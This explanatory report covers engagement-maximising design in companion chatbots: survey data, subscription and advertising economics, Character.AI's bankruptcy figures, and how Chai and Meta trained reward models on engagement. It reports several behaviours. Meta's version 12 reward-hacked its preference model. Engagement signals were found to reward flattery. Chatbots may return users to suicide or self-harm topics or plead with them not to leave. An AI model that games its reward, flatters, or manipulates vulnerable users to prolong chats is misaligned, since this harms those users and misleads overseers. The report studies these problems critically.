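# Engagement-maximising design in consumer chatbots and the return to harmful topics

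## What companion chatbots are and how engagement is measured

A companion chatbot is a chatbot offered more for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support than for tasks. It answers at any hour, usually in the voice of a character, and some users come back to the same character for weeks or months. Engagement-maximising design means building and tuning such a product so that people write more messages, return on more days and are less likely to leave. Some researchers, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits, argue that this practice can also make a chatbot return to the topics of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with people who are at risk.

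### The products and their users

Replika, launched in 2017, is among the best-known companion apps. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* that it had about 30 million users worldwide by 2024. Character.AI lets people create and talk to characters, including fictional figures, celebrities and original characters. Chai similarly offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors and fictional characters. The Chinese company MiniMax runs Talkie for international users and a sister app, Xingye, in China. Meta lets users make and share AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

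*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, distinguishes these products from general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It says an assistant should be knowledgeable, helpful, truthful and harmless, while a social chatbot should hold an engaging, human-like conversation.

People use general assistants as well as companion apps for companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that, among American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. The survey probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the pollsters first selected people who use models "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot", and because respondents could count a chatbot they used only for work. But a Pew Research Center survey, reported in Engadget's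 *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, found the same pattern among Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 59% had used ChatGPT and 9% Character.AI. Any account of AI companionship should therefore include general assistants, though evidence about a companion app may not apply to an assistant trained and sold for other purposes.

In November, Gault (2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* for the news site 404 Media. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains the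 link.

Other surveys give quite different figures, largely because their questions differ. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or about a third of all the children surveyed, discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. A year earlier, the same organisation's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, but only about one in three had used one for social interaction or relationships.

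The figures for adults vary in the same way. About one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A second chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that the share is one in five among adults under 30. Elon University's group of users is much larger, at 27% of adult internet users, but it includes people who had used AI only to amuse themselves. The lower figures are the better guide to how many people seek comfort from a chatbot, because the higher ones include a lot of use for curiosity and play.

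### How a chatbot writes a reply

Each of these products uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To write a reply, the model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

A model's context is the text it starts from. Nie and colleagues describe the context in Meta's system as three parts joined end to end: the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions; the character's instructions, or persona; and the conversation so far. Changing the persona changes the character but not the model. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, an account of Chai's system, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) therefore use "chatbot" for the model and "character" for the part it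 plays.

The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next except what training has built into it. An earlier message can shape a reply only if it is in the context. A message from ten minutes ago is still there, but the product has to put back one from last month. Products with persistent memory do this by storing information about a user and feeding it into later conversations.

A model makes a poor companion after its first round of training, so developers fine-tune it by continuing the training on a narrower collection of text. This shifts the model's style towards that text. Chai's developers chose novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made their chatbot bland.

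Developers often train a reward model, a separate model that scores a possible reply, given the conversation so far. It learns from labelled examples. Paid annotators can supply the labels by picking the better of two replies, or the developer can take a proxy label from user behaviour, such as whether the user wrote back. Proxy labels are cheap and plentiful but ambiguous, since people write back both when they are delighted and when they are upset.

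Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates several replies and sends the one with the highest score, leaving the underlying model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the underlying model's replies, and training changes that model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Companies evaluate a new version of a chatbot with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the change. Meta usually gives each version a tenth of the traffic for a week. A test that records only chatting can show that a change made people chat more, but not whether they felt better or worse.

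### What companies count

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes, sessions or days active. Research on chatbots often uses three measures. Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per conversation. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period.

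Suppose a company gives version A of an app to 100 new users and version B to another 100. Each version also starts the month with 20 existing subscribers. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean conversation length | new users' messages ÷ their conversations | 8,000 ÷ 400 = 20 | 6,000 ÷ 200 = 30 |
| Day-30 retention | new users chatting on day 30 ÷ all new users | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
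| Monthly churn | subscribers who leave ÷ subscribers at the start | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |

Version B's conversations are 50% longer, and it loses fewer subscribers. But it also keeps fewer newcomers, and they write 2,000 fewer messages in total. This could happen if B suits a devoted minority who enjoy long role-play but puts off most other people. Whether B is more engaging depends on which measure the company cares about.

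Engagement measures also move differently from one another in real products. Meta tracks engagement breadth, which is roughly how regularly the average user is active during the test, and engagement depth, the total amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. When its engineers tested their twelfth model version against the previous one, breadth was flat (up 0.05%) while depth fell by 2.9%. MiniMax's Hong Kong listing document reports that paying users of Talkie and Xingye rose from about 489,000 in the first nine months of 2024 to 1.39 million in the same period of 2025, while average spending per paying user fell from $7 to $5. Often, though, the measures rise together, as conversation length and retention did in Chai's tests.

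Speed also affects which measure a developer uses. Companies usually want to improve retention, according to Irvine and colleagues, but measuring it at day 30 requires keeping test users on the same chatbot for the whole period. Chai's developers could compare conversation lengths after about twelve hours, so they used conversation length to screen new reward models and ran the retention test only on those that beat the previous best.

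An average can also misrepresent typical use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 47 Replika conversations donated by users. The median, the length of the middle conversation, was 30 turns, but a few very long conversations raised the mean to 564. In a product with that pattern, a developer could raise the mean considerably by lengthening the chats of a handful of heavy users, with no change for anybody else.

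Headline user numbers also need careful reading. MiniMax counted 147.1 million cumulative users of Talkie and Xingye by September 2025, but an average of 20.1 million monthly active users over the preceding nine months. For an app, it counted each device that performed at least one action in the month as an active user, so someone who opened Talkie once counted the same as someone who talked to a character every night.

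### Which subjects are harmful, and when

The harmful topics in this report are suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Talking about them is not harmful in itself. Clinicians routinely ask patients about suicidal thoughts when assessing risk, and a person who can voice such thoughts gives others a chance to help. Yuan and colleagues list suicide prevention among the benefits of companion chatbots reported in earlier research, along with reduced loneliness and better emotional coping. One of Elon University's respondents described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action. The absence of judgment or action may make it easier to speak, but it also means that nobody steps in to help.

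A rise in talk about suicide is weak evidence of harm. Yuan and colleagues compared Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum, with other Reddit users as controls. They found more expression of emotion and grief afterwards, and more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Some of these people may have been getting worse, while others may have become more willing to say what they already felt, and word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

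Chu and colleagues argue that distress can deepen when a chatbot mirrors or goes along with a user's mood instead of challenging it, and they connect this with older psychological research on rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over one's distress. A reply does harm if it encourages self-injury, treats a hopeless belief as fact or praises someone for not eating. It may also do harm by pulling a person back to a painful subject they had managed to leave. But returning to the subject can be right, since a good friend who heard about suicidal thoughts on Monday would ask again on Tuesday.

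### Three ways a topic returns

A return to a topic means that the topic comes up again after it had lapsed. If a user and a chatbot discuss self-harm for forty messages without a break, there has been no return.

A chatbot may return to a harmful topic within a single chat. For example, a user might mention suicidal thoughts, then move on to an argument with a sister, and some messages later the chatbot might bring up the suicidal thoughts unprompted. This needs no special feature, because the earlier message is still in the context.

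The product may also bring up a harmful topic after the original conversation has ended. Persistent memory can add a stored note about an eating disorder to the context of a chat about holiday plans. A proactive message, which the chatbot sends before the user has written anything, can mention last week's crisis on the user's lock screen. In these cases, the company's choices about what to store and when to send a message matter as much as the model does.

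Finally, the user may return to the app and resume the subject. They may have opened it to talk about self-harm, or they may have seen the old conversation on the screen and continued it. In either case, the chatbot did not raise the subject, although the product's design may have contributed to the visit.

These routes can combine. Suppose a user receives a notification saying only that a character misses them, then opens the app and starts writing about self-harm. The product prompted the visit, but the user chose the subject. A transcript of the chat would show who brought up self-harm, but it might not include the notification, and it would not normally show what the product had stored about the user and fed to the model. An investigator needs the company's records for those facts.

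## Why companies profit from longer and more frequent conversations

A company that prompts people to return to a chatbot usually expects to make money from the visit. How much it makes depends on how it charges and how much it spends on computing for each reply, so a two-hour conversation can be profitable for one company and lose money for another.

### How usage becomes revenue

Many companion apps let people chat free of charge and earn their money from subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising or some mixture of these.

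A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether they send ten messages or ten thousand. The company gains when a free user subscribes or a subscriber stays another month, so it has most reason to watch the share of free users who subscribe (conversion) and the share of subscribers who cancel (churn). Longer conversations help the company only if they make people more likely to subscribe or stay.

In-app purchases are one-off payments for extras such as additional messages, images or virtual gifts. At MiniMax, users' total spending roughly doubled because growth in the number of paying users outweighed the fall in their average spending. A company can also earn a lot from a few enthusiasts, which gives it a reason to encourage strong attachment in a minority of users. If it sells the messages themselves, the revenue from long conversations covers the cost of running them.

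Advertisers pay for views or clicks, as they do on social media, so an app earns more when more people use it, visit more often and stay longer. But advertisers pay more to reach somebody who is about to buy something. The examples of users in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post about advertising in ChatGPT, include people choosing business software or planning a renovation. A five-minute conversation about a new kitchen may be worth more to an advertiser than an hour-long conversation about loneliness. Companion chats probably involve fewer people who are about to buy something, so a companion app that depends on advertising needs a great many views.

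In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) argues that the "attention economy" pushes companies to maximise their number of users, the time those users spend and the sensitive information they disclose. This argument fits apps funded by advertising better than apps funded by subscriptions, where extra time does not by itself bring in more money.

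### What a subscriber is worth

Subscription companies often estimate a customer's lifetime value, the total profit they expect from that customer before he or she leaves. In its simplest form:

lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

The margin is what remains of the monthly fee after the cost of serving the customer. Suppose the margin is $10 and 10% of subscribers leave each month. Of every 100 people who pay in the first month, 90 pay in the second, 81 in the third, and so on. Over all months, that averages ten payments per person, so a subscriber is worth $100. If the company reduces the share who leave each month to 8%, the average rises to 12.5 payments and the value to $125.

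Cutting churn by two percentage points therefore adds a quarter to the value of every new subscriber. To get the same result from its prices, the company would have to raise its margin to $12.50 without driving any subscribers away. The higher value also lets it spend up to $125 on marketing to win a subscriber, while a rival with 10% churn can spend only $100.

The formula assumes that churn stays constant, although new subscribers often leave faster than established ones. It also counts a dollar earned in two years as equal to a dollar today, and assumes that every subscriber costs the same to serve, which is a poor assumption for chatbots.

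### What a heavy user costs

Every reply uses time on expensive computer chips, but a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however many replies they get. In the next illustration, each subscriber pays $10 a month and each reply costs the company a tenth of a cent. The figures, including the churn rates, are invented and leave out staff, marketing and app-store fees.

| Subscriber's habit | Replies a month | Computing cost | Monthly margin | Churn | Lifetime value |
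|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat every day | 20 × 30 = 600 | $0.60 | $9.40 | 10% | $94 |
| Long chat once a week | 400 × 4 = 1,600 | $1.60 | $8.40 | 20% | $42 |
| Long chat every day | 400 × 30 = 12,000 | $12.00 | −$2.00 | 5% | −$40 |

The subscriber who has a long chat every day is the most engaged and the most loyal, but the company loses $2 a month on them. They stay for twenty months on average, so their loyalty increases the total loss. A subscriber who visits briefly every day is worth more than twice as much as a weekly visitor, mainly because of the assumption in this example that a daily habit halves churn. That seems plausible, but a company would have to check it against its own records.

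A company with costs like these would want people to return often and keep each visit fairly short. It could cap the number of messages, move heavy users to a smaller, cheaper model, or limit how much of the conversation the model processes for each reply. Without that last limit, or some way of reusing earlier calculations, the model has to process about twenty times as much conversation for the 400th reply as for the 20th, because the conversation grows with every message. One very long chat can then cost far more than the same number of messages split across short chats. The table doesn't include this effect.

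With advertising, too, longer conversations are profitable only if the ads earn more than the replies cost. If advertisers pay $5 for a thousand views, each view earns half a cent. An app that shows one ad for every ten replies would spend one cent on those replies, at the cost assumed above, and would lose money on every extra minute of chat. If computing became 80% cheaper, the ten replies would cost a fifth of a cent and every extra minute would earn a profit. Falling computing costs could therefore remove one of the main commercial reasons to keep conversations short.

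### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of its finances that shows these sums in a real business in unusual detail. Rijo (2026) goes through that account in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, written for PPC Land, an advertising news site.

In August 2026, Character.AI took in about $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. It had introduced advertising only in mid-2025, and advertising revenue had grown fivefold in thirteen months. But the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is about $7 million a month, more than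 the app's revenue in August.

Adams put the number of monthly users at about 12 million. On these figures, the average user cost about 58 cents a month in computing and brought in 44 cents, only 21 of them from advertising. If subscribers paid around $10 a month, there were about 280,000 of them, or just over 2% of users. Free users must then have cost more than they brought in, unless subscribers did most of the chatting.

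Adams also told the court that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on Character.AI. An earlier chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had given figures of 80 minutes a day and 20 million monthly users. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared those 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. If Anand and Adams measured the same thing, time per user rose by half while total time fell by about a tenth, which could happen if casual users left and devoted ones stayed. The comparison is uncertain because Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for under-18s in October 2025 and, as Rijo points out, it is unclear from the filing whether its figures date from before or after that change. Two hours a day is very high engagement for any app, but the company still went bankrupt.

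Lawsuits over harm to young users contributed to the failure. Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But the company also told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). It had lowered the product's quality to make it cheaper to run, but that had not saved enough money.

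Character.AI may not be typical. Replika and Chai belong to private American companies that do not have to publish accounts, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they also lose money. A company with a smaller model or a larger share of paying users could do much better. PYMNTS puts the mobile revenue of AI companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023.

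### Investors, rivals and data

A company may want more users even while it loses money on them, because investors often pay for growth long before there is much revenue. Koebler notes that Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In January 2024 its subscriptions still brought in only about $0.6 million a month. The investors were presumably betting more on the size and devotion of its audience, or on its founders' reputation, than on its income. Claypool quotes one of those founders, Noam Shazeer, as saying "There are billions of lonely people out here" when he described the potential market on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast.

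Competition adds to the pressure to keep users talking. Claypool reports that Appfigures, which tracks app sales, counted at least 337 companion products with revenue, more than a third of them launched in 2025. A user who is bored with one character can download another for free.

Most people who try a companion app seem to stop using it. Character.AI had about 163 million current and past users, according to a court filing that Rijo cites, so its 12 million monthly users were about 7% of everyone who had ever used it. The equivalent figure for Talkie and Xingye is about 14%. These figures show how many more newcomers an app could keep by becoming harder to stop using, though they don't measure churn among subscribers, because both totals include people who looked once out of curiosity.

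A chatbot that pleads with users not to leave may get a few more messages from them but also make them more eager to cancel.

Conversations also provide training data, because developers can derive proxy labels from them. Longer and more frequent chats provide more data, although each additional conversation probably improves a model less than the one before.

The sale of Character.AI gives a rough idea of what such data is worth to a buyer. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, first offered $10 million for the consumer app and its user data, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The attorneys general of 42 states tried to block the sale because it included children's chats. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

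Smirks and Pangs won the auction of Character.AI's assets in December (Dent, 2026, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). Its bid was worth more than $32 million and covered the brand, the apps, the AI models and other assets, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI says that the buyer will receive user data to keep the service running, and that under-18s' accounts are not part of the deal.

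The winning bid came to about $2.70 per monthly user for the whole platform, so this buyer cannot have valued the chat logs highly. A large AI developer might value them more. But for a company like Character.AI, data looks like a weaker reason to prolong conversations than subscriptions, advertising or the hope of impressing investors.

### What companies say they aim for

"Our goal isn't to hold your attention", OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. But it also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

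These aims suit a subscription business, which profits when customers stay subscribed but has to pay to generate every extra reply. They also leave OpenAI measuring engagement by how often people return. People return because a tool is useful, but also out of habit, loneliness or dependence, and OpenAI cannot tell these motives apart by counting visits.

OpenAI gained a second reason to care about usage in February 2026, when it began selling advertising in ChatGPT. By the end of August, it was earning ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, and said that advertising helped pay for the free version of a service with more than a billion weekly users. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and was selling ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized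 Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief gave an annual rate of $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. These rates project revenue from a short period over a full year, so a shopping holiday can inflate them.

Before OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT, free users who never subscribed brought it no direct revenue, however long their conversations. Now it can earn more when they use ChatGPT more. This changes the company's incentives, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has started training ChatGPT to prolong conversations.

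Engineers at companies with social chatbots have been more open about pursuing engagement. Chai's developers put "engagement" in their paper's title, and both they and Meta's engineers reported using engagement measures to choose between models. Their papers are better evidence than a public statement of principles because they record what developers did.

Replika's internal research found that many of its heavy users were struggling with illness, trauma, divorce or job loss, according to a Harvard case study that Claypool cites on the company's attempts to make money. Executives and investors considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, mentioned the risk to users' health and to the company's reputation if somebody came to the app and then harmed themselves. This is one company's research, reported at second hand, and other apps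 may attract different people. Where the pattern holds, a developer who tunes a chatbot to please its most active users is tuning it largely to people in difficulty, whether or not anyone intends it.

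## How a chatbot is trained to keep people talking

Two companies have described in detail how they tuned a social chatbot for engagement. Chai Research published its method in 2023, when its chatbot ran on a model that is tiny by today's standards, so the paper is useful mainly for its experiments. Meta published its account in March 2026, covering fifteen successive versions of the model behind its AI characters.

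### Chai's labels

Chai started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and fine-tuned it on novels. Irvine and colleagues then needed examples of good and bad replies to train a reward model. They took proxy labels from the app's logs instead of paying people to judge replies. Their dataset holds 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply and paired with a record of what the user did next.

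In its simplest form, the main label counted a reply as good if the user sent at least one more message after it, and as bad otherwise. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies, the first nine are good and the tenth is bad. A stricter form required at least two more messages, so the ninth reply is bad too. The stricter form worked better, though the paper gives the size of the improvement only as a placeholder, "X%". Requiring four or eight more messages brought no extra benefit.

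Using this label means assuming that a conversation ends because the last reply or two were dull. A user who stops for dinner produces the same label as one who stops out of boredom. Over millions of conversations, these unrelated interruptions should partly cancel out, because their timing doesn't depend on what the chatbot wrote. But whenever a reply helps somebody bring a conversation to a satisfying end, it will count as bad.

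Long conversations also supply more of the data, because each conversation appears in the dataset once for every reply in it. A conversation with 400 replies contributes 400 examples, 399 of which count as good under the simplest label, while a newcomer who leaves after three replies contributes three. Unless the developer corrects for this, the reward model learns mostly from people who already talk a lot. Irvine and colleagues do not mention a correction.

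Chai tried two other labels. The "no retry" label counted a reply as good if the user did not press the app's button for requesting a different one. For the other label, the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. The ratings were of little use, probably because 84% of them were four stars. Reward models trained on ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%, while one trained on 12 million examples of the continuation label lengthened them by 51%.

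### From a score to a reply

Chai's reward model was a second, much smaller language model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It took as input a possible reply and the recent conversation, 256 tokens (words or word fragments) in the later tests. It then estimated the probability that the reply was good under the chosen label. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot generated four replies and the app sent the one with the highest probability.

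Chai Research's published tests used best-of-N selection, with N set at four, and involved no reinforcement learning. On its blog, the company calls the whole pipeline reinforcement learning with human feedback, but Irvine and colleagues treated selection as a quick first step towards reinforcement learning.

Choosing from more candidates lengthened conversations further, by 6.9% with eight replies and 13.6% with sixteen, compared with four. Chai still stayed with four. Each doubling also doubled the computing cost, and generating more replies can keep the user waiting. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%.

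Increasing the number of training examples tenfold added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only five. An app with many users therefore has an advantage over a small rival, since it collects these examples at no extra cost. The reward model also lengthened conversations by about as much on a chatbot that other developers had fine-tuned from GPT-J, so what it had learned was not specific to Chai's own chatbot.

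### Longer chats and return visits

Irvine and colleagues used conversation length as a stand-in for retention, so they also measured both in the same experiment. They divided new users into four groups, gave three of them reward models trained on different labels, and followed everyone for thirty days. The table shows each group's results relative to the group without a reward model.

| Label used to train the reward model | Conversation length | Share of replies retried | Day-30 retention |
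|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 newcomers would have been chatting on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% increase means 13 were. Irvine and colleagues do not give the actual shares.

The "continues" label increased conversation length the most and retention the least. The "no retry" label barely lengthened conversations but had twice the effect on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about plus or minus 4.5 points. If these margins are standard errors, which is unclear from the paper, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its standard error and so probably real. On that reading, the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be chance.

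Long sessions and return visits are therefore different targets, and training for one only partly improves the other. It is unclear why the "no retry" label did so well on retention, since it reduced retries no more than the other labels did. Perhaps a jarring reply often prompts a few more messages that day but makes the user less likely to open the app the next day.

The paper's abstract obscures this result by presenting an increase of up to 70% in conversation length as something that "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. But in the thirty-day test, the reward model that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

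According to Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, Chai later cut its test cycles from three or four weeks to three or four hours and was deploying more than 100 models a week, with 1.4 million people using the app each day. A test that lasts a few hours cannot measure thirty-day retention, so unless Chai follows the winning models for longer, as it did in 2023, its tests will favour models that keep people writing in a single sitting.

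### How Meta builds a new version

Nie and colleagues define their goal as improving the breadth and depth of engagement. They could not train a model on those measures directly, because a training algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the model's parameters would change the score, and it cannot do this for a measure such as the number of days on which somebody chats. Meta's engineers therefore trained reward models as substitutes. They repeated the process for each version of the chatbot, and after the public launch in July 2024 they could use new conversations from the version then in service.

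The process starts with conversation logs. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, discards near-duplicates and adjusts the mix of those that remain. At least 10% of the sample consists of opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no single character may supply more than 3%. The engineers also balance short and long conversations to account for both newcomers and "power users". This should reduce the bias towards heavy users that Chai's dataset is likely to have.

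Trained annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. The engineers use the choices to train a preference model, a reward model that gives each reply a score *r* in its context *x*. Training makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

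loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, chosen reply) − *r*(*x*, rejected reply) )

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If the chosen reply scores two points more than the rejected one, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the two replies score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected reply scores two points more, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the model more strongly to correct the mistake.

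Annotators often disagree about which reply is more engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. When all three agreed, trained preference models picked the same reply 71% to 73% of the time, up from 67% before training. The models matched the choice of a single randomly chosen annotator only 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 59% before training. The preference model has therefore learned a rough average of the annotators' tastes, which is a weak guide to what any one person will enjoy.

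The engineers also trained user-signal models, which predict what a user will do after a reply. One, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user writes again within ten minutes. It resembles Chai's main label but adds a time limit. Others predict whether the user will leave a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or written feedback.

The engineers first use the scores in rejection sampling. For each message in the sample, a model writes several replies and the reward models score them. The best reply joins the training data if it scores above a set threshold, and the engineers later fine-tune the chatbot on the collected replies. Unlike Chai's system, which chose among replies while the user waited, Meta's chooses during training, so the preference becomes part of the chatbot.

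After a short round of fixes for safety and style, the chatbot is trained with reinforcement learning. The preference model scores the chatbot's replies to real conversations, and a penalty discourages the new model from becoming too different from earlier ones. Recent conversations work better for this training than old ones. In an A/B test, a model trained on messages sent to the latest version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained on messages sent to earlier versions.

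Training improves one reply at a time, with the conversation so far held fixed. This means it does not directly reward the chatbot for steering the conversation over the next twenty messages, although a reply that prompts the user to respond may still score well.

### What Meta's tests measured

Each new version then went through an A/B test lasting seven days. Nie and colleagues define the two measures roughly as follows:

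breadth = the average, over all users in the group, of (periods with any engagement ÷ periods in the test)

depth = total engagement in the group ÷ number of users with any engagement

Depth can count, for example, the total number of messages a user sends. Suppose a group of three users is tracked over seven one-day periods. Ana chats every day and sends 200 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends 10, and Cal never chats. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 1/7 and 0, which is 38%, and depth is 210 ÷ 2 = 105 messages per active user. If a new version leads Cal to send one message, breadth rises to 43% but depth falls to 70, although nobody has written less. Similarly, a version that puts off casual users may raise depth even if nobody writes more.

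The next table gives results for the eight versions Meta released after the launch. The last two columns show win rates, the share of test prompts on which a preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. One column uses prompts from the public's conversations, and the other uses prompts from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
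|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

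The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, which is true for breadth and depth separately. Six versions improved both, and four of those had statistically significant gains in both.

If every gain lasted and each built on the one before, the eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. These figures are probably too high, because a week is too short to tell a lasting change from the appeal of something new. Part of the improvement also came from pictures. Version 9 introduced images on request. Version 10 began adding them unprompted, and Nie and colleagues describe this as the main reason for that version's gain in breadth. They also caution that the app's overall growth in engagement was not entirely due to new models.

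### The failure of version 12

In 70.7% of comparisons on the public's prompts, Meta's preference model scored version 12's replies above version 11's, the highest win rate of any version. But active users chatted less than before, and the win rate on internal prompts was 43.7%.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A preference model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning had led the chatbot to produce different kinds of reply, which scored well but did not appeal to people. This is a form of reward hacking, and the engineers noticed it because they could compare the first score with a second score and a live test.

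The developers responded by deciding that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. They report that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but by their own figures version 14 reached 68.1% on the public's prompts, and it had the largest gain in breadth of all. Version 11 was over the limit too. A wide gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14. This rule is tentative, though, because there was only one clear failure.

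### Why Meta limited its use of user signals

Predictions of user behaviour might seem the obvious reward for a chatbot meant to be engaging. In a small study, p(continue) and the thumbs-up model even ranked versions much as the preference model did. But Meta's engineers decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning, because they found four biases that a chatbot could exploit:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learns to favour wordy answers over questions.
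- Users often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when thanks and flattery are common, so flattery scores well.
- Positive reactions are more common in some activities than in others. A model can therefore predict them by recognising, say, romantic role-play, without judging the reply at all.
- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12. They kept p(continue) and the thumbs-up model as extra scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling, which only selects among replies that a model has already written. Reinforcement learning would have let the chatbot keep changing its replies to get a higher score.

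User behaviour still influences the chatbot. Replies that score well on p(continue) are more likely to enter the training data. The reward in reinforcement learning comes from annotators who were asked to pick the more engaging reply, and the engineers judge each finished version by engagement. Meta restricted one way of training on user behaviour, but engagement remained the goal.

### Safety filters and missing measures

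Nie and colleagues describe several layers of safety checks at Meta. When people create or change a character, automatic classifiers reject it if it breaks the rules. During a chat, the classifiers block unsafe messages from both the user and the chatbot. They also remove unsafe conversations from the logs before training. A new model has to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies.

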